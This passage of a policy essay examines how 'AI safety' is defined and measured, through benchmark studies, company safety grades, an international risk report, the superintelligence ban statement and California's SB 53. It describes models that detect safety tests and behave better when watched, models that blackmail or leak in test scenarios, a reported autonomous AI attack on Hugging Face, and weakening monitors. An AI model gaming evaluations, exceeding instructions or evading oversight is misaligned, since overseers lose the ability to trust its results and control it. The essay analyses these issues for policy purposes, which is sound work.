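Later research supports the objection that the choice of models matters. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each record is unsafe. Across the first nine models tested, the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was only 0.16.

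The choice of metric matters as much. On the same 20 models, R-Judge's headline score, F1, correlated at 0.76 with MMLU. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

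Wang and colleagues also found that the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it correctly cleared only 4% of the harmless records, the lowest share of any model. Its AgentHarm score may be good partly because it is less able to complete tasks of any kind. Wang and colleagues do not consider the disagreement a fault in the tests, because the tests measure different behaviours. Still, buyers who relied on different scores could choose different models.

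One of their results bears directly on loss of control. In fictional scenarios that gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour). They also tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks (+0.60). The sample was small, and the team had already seen other correlations weaken as they added models. If this result holds, the models that customers find most useful may also be the most inclined to misbehave when given such opportunities.

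Two other studies from 2026 tested whether "safety" is a single thing that a benchmark can measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. The first is strictness in refusing requests. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. The second ability, which TruthfulQA helps to define, was almost unrelated to the first. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in results, and three explained 77%.

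*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models similarly, while those with the same safety label often did not. The study does not treat the disagreement as evidence of bad design, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

Together with Ren and colleagues' finding, these results suggest that one overall score summarizes language models' capabilities fairly well but their safety poorly. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and methods. The eight benchmarks in the first study mostly concern what a model says or refuses to say, so a set that included experiments on loss of control might be even more varied.

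### Two errors that "safetywashing" can hide

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for the error of counting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. People also use the word for counting a gain against one risk as a gain against another. A single claim can involve both errors. A company makes the first if it trains a larger model and reports the higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. A minister makes the second if he concludes from that report that the model is less likely to help a terrorist.

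Psychologists use the term "jangle fallacy" for the belief that two things differ because they have different names, as when "truthfulness" and "general ability" turn out to be much the same on a test. The opposite mistake, the "jingle fallacy", is believing that two things are the same because they share a name, as when one person uses "safety" for polite answers and another uses it for human control of AI systems.

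Only the second error follows directly from a broad definition, because the shared name makes it easy to make. The first can occur under any definition. Some of the benchmarks most closely correlated with capability are used by researchers worried about catastrophe. QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are common in research on how people could supervise systems smarter than themselves, and their correlations with capability were 88.8% and 77.7%. The three main bias benchmarks all had low correlations. If Ren and colleagues had dropped bias from their study and kept supervision, the share of benchmarks that mainly measured capability would have risen.

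People who cite *Safetywashing* as evidence against a broad definition are therefore pointing to the wrong error. The study gives policymakers good reason to distrust many "safety" scores, but it does not show that including present harms caused the problem. The 2026 studies are more relevant to the second error, because they show that success on one safety test is often a poor predictor of success on another.

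### Nine companies' grades

The Future of Life Institute regularly publishes an index that gives companies an overall safety grade and a separate grade for existential safety, so readers can compare the two. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven experts, including Krueger, graded the evidence, and each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

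| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No company's grade for existential safety is higher than its overall grade, and for six companies it is lower. Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall score, so it has little effect on the overall grade. Anthropic's overall score is 2.66 on a scale where a C+ starts at 2.3 and a D+ covers scores from 1.3 up to 1.7. If its score for existential safety fell to zero, its overall score would drop by less than 0.3, and it would keep its C+.

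The overall grade is a better guide to how the companies compare. The three companies with the best overall grades also have the three best grades for existential safety, so someone choosing among developers could reasonably use the overall grade. But it overstates how ready the leading developer is for a catastrophe.

The two grades can also move in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+ overall and a D for existential safety. By summer 2026, its overall grade had fallen to C while its existential safety grade had risen to D+. A reader who followed only the overall grade would have missed a small improvement on the gravest risk, the reverse of what critics of a broad definition fear. However, the changes are slight, and the institute had added two indicators and a panellist between the two editions.

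The index as a whole would mislead few readers, because the Future of Life Institute prints the grades for all six areas under the overall grade and calls existential safety the industry's weakest area. The news coverage could also have been much more misleading. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) summarises the results in one sentence that reports both Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to combat existential threats.

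Even the separate grade for existential safety rates a company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models in internal use, its technical research and its support for outside researchers, rather than how much risk remains. A company could improve on all four while the danger from its models grew faster. OpenAI had just received one of the two best grades for existential safety when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. FLI had stopped collecting evidence for the grades on 3 June.

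The grades for current harms are also limited because they draw on safety benchmarks. FLI acknowledges that these probably understate real-world harms such as wrongful deaths, delusions associated with chatbots and damage to education. A company with a good grade for current harms may therefore still be causing a lot of harm that the benchmarks miss.

### What officials have concluded

There is little direct evidence that officials or legislators have mistaken progress on lesser harms for a fall in catastrophic risk. The strongest support for the claim is that official statements sometimes make this mistake easy. A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announced that the safeguards on AI models were improving and that "huge strides are being made". The time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak",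 a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

This is a real gain against misuse, and it matters for catastrophic risk if the safeguards protect information about weapons. But a determined attacker can still put in the several hours needed to get past them. The gain also has little bearing on loss of control, because a model that pursues its own aims does not need a user to trick it. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, gave only the good news, and a busy legislator might have remembered only that.

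However, the same press release said that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies. At most, the release shows how a reader could draw the wrong conclusion. It concerns one kind of safeguard rather than a broad average, and it does not show that a minister concluded catastrophe had become less likely.

Other official documents distinguish between kinds of risk. Fearnley and Habli describe a discussion paper for the 2023 summit in Britain that used "safety" broadly but divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Two years later, Peter Kyle's letter about the renamed institute distinguished the risk of people misusing models from risks that come from the models themselves. The officials who wrote them evidently understood that progress on one kind of risk doesn't necessarily mean progress on another.

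Trump's dismissal of catastrophic risk, the best-known by an official, doesn't fit the theory either. He called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but he did not argue that researchers had made AI safer. Politicians can underestimate a risk because they distrust the people who warn about it or because taking it seriously would be expensive, and a more precise term would not change either reason.

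The lack of examples does not prove that the mistake is rare. A legislator who skimmed a summary and lost interest in catastrophic risk would leave no record of why. A budget or committee report would be better evidence if it cited progress on a problem such as harmful chatbot answers as a reason to do less about loss of control. Researchers could also show some legislative staff only the average from the five-risk example, show others all five scores, and ask both groups whether loss of control had become more likely. Until someone finds such a document or runs such a test, the claim that a broad term misleads policymakers is plausible but mostly unsupported.

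### Safety cases and the demand to name the harm

Fearnley and Habli argue that a wider meaning can make people more precise. When "safe" mainly meant free from physical injury, an engineer could expect readers to know which harms it ruled out. Once the word might cover injury, discrimination, emotional dependence or extinction, the engineer has to specify which. They expect this to improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago and are now established in sectors such as transport and energy.

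Suppose a hospital wants to use a chatbot to book appointments. Its safety case might claim that the chatbot recognises urgent symptoms and serves patients equally well whatever dialect they speak, and give test results for each claim. If the hospital then described the chatbot as safe in every respect, a regulator could see that the hospital had offered no evidence about data leaks. A good safety case also explains how much risk remains, who bears it and why the benefits justify it, which an overall score cannot do.

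Fearnley and Habli add that a broad view of risk helps people see interactions between harms that separate fields might miss. This shows what a broad definition makes possible, but they give no example of a developer that became more explicit because "safety" had taken on a broader meaning. A safety case is also precise mostly because of its format. An engineer using the narrow definition would still have to say whether the argument concerned bioweapons or loss of control. Without a required format, a broad term lets a company choose the vaguest claim available. Their reply is therefore convincing for regulators who demand and read a safety case, but it does not help a legislator who sees only the press release.

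### When a narrow measure misleads

Even if policymakers insisted on a separate score for loss of control, it could mislead them, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

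Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluations and never in real use, evaluators will see the bad behaviour in only 1% of evaluations (10% of the remaining 10%), a tenth of the true rate. These numbers are invented, and a model that notices a test will not always behave differently.

One remedy is to use realistic data and tool responses in tests, as AIAIAI.FYI recommends to software developers, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. This will become harder if models keep getting better at noticing inconsistencies. Safety scores on loss-of-control tests could then rise between generations because newer models were better at recognising evaluations, and even a policymaker who defined "AI safety" narrowly would read the rise as good news.

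Governments can supplement tests by having AI agents monitored in actual use. Typically, one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning, and tries to stop the agent before it causes harm. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release model tests, finds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

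## Can a movement keep a wide coalition and a narrow definition?

A broad definition can hide a rise in the most serious risk. In one case, an average of five scores went up even though protection against loss of control got worse. A narrow definition may put off people whose votes or skills the field needs. To avoid both problems, some campaigners, scientists and lawmakers have united around a single demand, and others have divided a broad term into named parts. An institution can also give each concern its own team, and a legislature can write a threshold into law.

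### One demand, many reasons

Before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the 33 principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, it organised a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers would proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". This demand is one sentence long and does not mention "AI safety". A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

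FLI launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice (President Obama's national security adviser), evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects supporters' reasons, which differ widely. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "our common humanity". The AI researcher Stuart Russell cited developers' own estimates of the chance of extinction. He described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. As in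 the campaign against the moratorium on state AI laws, people could support the demand without agreeing on what was wrong.

A narrow demand does not always have this effect. In March 2023, FLI published a letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months because of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural* that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who also worked on AI's risks to society. These researchers thought the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harms the industry was already causing. The 2025 preamble gave such people more reasons to sign, though some may still have stayed away.

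*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, places the statement between the pause letter and a sentence published in May 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the sentence, which asked for no particular policy. The pause letter did ask for one, and critics have since used it to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause.

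Soon after its launch, the statement had 32,214 signatures. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. But the statement has not led to a prohibition. The closest proposal in the US Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, which goes well beyond what the signatories endorsed.

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Some models already deceive people in tests, so that clause might apply to systems far below superintelligence.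 *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the ban would be permanent, whereas the statement calls for one that scientists and the public could end. Someone who signed the statement because they shared Russell's interpretation of it could oppose the bill without contradicting themselves.

Potential supporters soon disagreed about the details. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". A week earlier, Sanders and Bannon had both spoken at an FLI-organised assembly in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI before turning to domestic rules. The cause may also become identified with one party. *Progressive Democrats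 push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress want Democratic presidential candidates to make it a priority.

When the statement appeared, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had objected that no concrete version of it would feel nice to sign. He argued that without global coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a global body able to prevent this might be worse. He especially disliked the condition about proving safety, because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, was surprised by this because he saw the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

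Max Tegmark, then FLI's president, replied that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of the statement, whose declared aim was to make opposition to a race widely known. But those campaigners eventually needed a minimum age and a list of jobs. Ball answered that those rules are far easier to put into practice. The main weakness of a narrow demand is that its supporters postpone their disagreements until someone drafts a law.

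Governments have moved a little closer to the statement's position. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Hugging Face attack is a more likely cause of the declaration than signatures collected a year earlier.

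FLI no longer relies on a single demand. Aguirre asked every country for licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) added a request for investment in hardware that could verify an international agreement. These measures are more useful to a government than a general prohibition, but each gives some signatories a new reason to disagree.

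### Named parts under a broad term

Governments at the 2023 summit in Britain commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories and describes the evidence for each of eight risks. The table gives its findings as of February 2026.

| Category | Risk | State of the evidence |
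|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, blackmail and other criminal content | Harm is well documented, but data on how common it is are limited |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | AI text can persuade as well as human text in experiments; real use is not yet widespread |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
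| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability | Systems invent facts and write flawed code too often for many high-stakes uses |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant ones |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets | No effect on total employment, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers |
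| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | Early signs of weaker critical thinking, and of loneliness among a small share of users of companion apps |

This is disaggregated reporting, which states results separately for each kind of risk. Readers can't mistake good news about employment for good news about bioweapons, because no overall score combines them. It also follows Aguirre's 2024 advice that people should name their particular worry, while keeping "AI Safety" in the title.

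People who disagree about the definition of AI safety worked on the same document. The senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, who defended the broad meaning in 2024, and Stuart Russell. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Stephen Casper, who had both argued against a narrow focus on existential risk, were in the writing group. They did not have to agree on which risk was worst, since Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. But the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations would have attracted experts anyway, so the format only partly explains why they took part.

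The main weakness is that someone has to choose the parts. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left the broader concerns to others, including a United Nations scientific panel. They explain the change, but a reader who compared only the two tables of contents might think that bias was no longer a safety problem or had been solved.

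The new boundary falls between the broad and narrow definitions. It still includes job losses and companion apps but no longer includes discrimination, so the team chose risks more for their novelty and uncertainty than for their severity. A researcher who studies biased lending has lost a place in the assessment, even though it is not limited to catastrophe.

The categories also have to be narrow enough to separate different risks. "Malfunctions" includes both invented facts and loss of control, and a more capable model may invent fewer facts while becoming harder to control. A minister given one summary per category could make the same mistake as one given an average.

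Separate entries can go out of date too. The evidence in this edition predates December 2025, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face seven months later. The attack does not strictly contradict the entry on loss of control, which concerns systems that nobody has a clear way to regain control of. But the entry would have given an official too reassuring a picture in August 2026.

### Separate teams in one institution

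Bristow and colleagues presented their paper at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, in 2024. They argue that the division between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" misdescribes a wider range of views, and they propose five strategies:

- Build institutions that cover all the concerns, with different teams or departments responsible for different ones.
- Bring people from many disciplines and backgrounds into joint projects.
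- Test disputed claims empirically where possible.
- Say so publicly when the "other side" is right.
- Where appropriate, let the public contribute to decisions such as how developers fine-tune a model.

Some of these strategies have already worked on a small scale. For example, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested the disputed claim about distraction. The international assessment is the kind of joint project the second strategy recommends.

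The proposal for separate teams is more controversial. It lets an organisation employ people with different priorities without making them agree on which matter most. Drawing on political science, Bristow and colleagues warn that conflict tends to escalate when people sort themselves into mutually exclusive groups. A shared employer could reduce that sorting if staff from different teams met regularly, but separate teams could also reproduce it within the organisation.

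The British government's technology department is a real but imperfect example. When the AI Security Institute stopped working on bias in 2025, other programmes in the department still worked on it, so the department could say it had not abandoned the subject. But a small programme is much less prominent than a national institute.

That example also points to the main weakness, which is that an organisation can shrink or close a separate team without disturbing the rest of its work. OpenAI did this with its Superalignment team.

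Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, recommend that AI labs not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They want researchers who study offensive output to follow work on the inner mechanisms of models, and researchers who study deceptive AI to learn from studies of misinformation. Renaming catastrophe work would not satisfy them, because they oppose any separate discipline devoted only to existential risk.

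Their advice is most convincing where the same work serves both purposes. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, mattered both to customers and to anyone worried about loss of control, so having two teams run them separately would waste effort. The advice is less convincing where the aims conflict. If reducing invented facts also makes a model better at deceiving its overseers, a merged team under commercial pressure might never raise the problem. A separate team would have a reason to raise it, although a senior manager would still have to decide what to do.

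A company could combine the two approaches by letting staff run tests together while making a named person responsible for each grave risk. That person would need a protected budget and access to the board. Researchers could test whether this works better than a full merger or a full separation, for instance by comparing how many serious faults each kind of company finds before releasing a model.

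### A threshold written into law

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, gives "catastrophic risk" a legal meaning that does not depend on what anyone understands by "safety". The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must concern a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage to property. A frontier model must also contribute materially to the harm by doing at least one of the following:

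- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that is easy to find elsewhere, and lawful activity by the federal government. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

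Lawmakers can bargain over a number more easily than over the meaning of a word. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people. Halving it made the law cover more incidents without reopening the argument over whether bias is a safety problem.

By contrast, the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights defines safety broadly. As Tech Policy Press explains, its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", covers unintended harm, including discrimination and bias, and calls for limits on the use of data and for independent audits. A bank's biased loan model would violate that principle, but it could never count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people it harmed, because refusing loans is not among the kinds of conduct that law lists.

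The Blueprint could therefore appeal to people with many different concerns, but a company could not tell from the principle alone when it had to act. Tech Policy Press calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept that lets communities cooperate without sharing a precise definition. That vagueness is useful while people are forming an alliance, but in court a company can use it to dispute whether an unfair decision made its system "unsafe".

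Like SB 53, laws in New York and Illinois now cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53's first year, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management but gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The resulting evidence is meant to inform later rules.

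The main weakness of a precise threshold is that serious events can fall just outside it. Three incidents that killed 40 people each would cause 120 deaths, but none would reach the threshold for catastrophe. The law covers some of this gap by requiring developers to report any loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. But an autonomous attack on another company that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion could fall outside all these provisions.

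Something like this happened within a year. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considered the omission a mistake. The law requires officials to review each year only the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. The definition of catastrophic risk is not one of these, so the review would not automatically correct the problem.

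Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to write new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, the stronger bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps towards mandatory standards in November. A precise law can therefore be a starting point for a wider one, though in this case it took an attack to prompt the expansion.

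Even the sponsors of the state laws expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published in September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), including Wiener, ask the leading labs to negotiate a slower pace of development that outsiders can verify. They want this in addition to government action.

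### Choosing between the arrangements

A group can use different arrangements for different purposes. Wiener wrote a precise threshold into law and later joined a broad appeal to companies, which required no agreement on numbers. The conditions can also conflict. A group that expects catastrophe within a few years may need voters' support quickly and still have to give legislators an exact text. The table matches each condition to the arrangement the cases favour, though each entry rests on only one or two cases.

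| Condition | Arrangement that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe seems likely and near | A narrow demand, addressed to companies as well as governments | The state sponsors asked labs to slow down because they expected AI to outpace legislation |
| Catastrophe seems distant, or people disagree about its likelihood | A broad term with named parts | Bengio and colleagues' contributors did not have to agree on a ranking of risks |
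| The same measures reduce both kinds of harm | A joint team | OpenAI's release tests were relevant to customers and to loss of control |
| The measures differ or conflict | Separate teams in one institution | Britain's institute kept its work on grave risks while other programmes dealt with bias |
| The audience is researchers | A broad term with named parts | They can see how strong the evidence is for each risk |
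| The audience is voters | A narrow demand | Hardin reports that 64% of Americans polled wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable |
| The audience is legislators | A legal threshold | California enacted one, and two other states passed similar laws |
| The group needs numbers | A narrow demand with few details | The statement drew over 71,000 signatures, but potential allies disagreed once a bill added details |
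| The group needs precision | A legal threshold with frequent review | SB 53 specifies what counts as catastrophic, but it missed the attack on Hugging Face |
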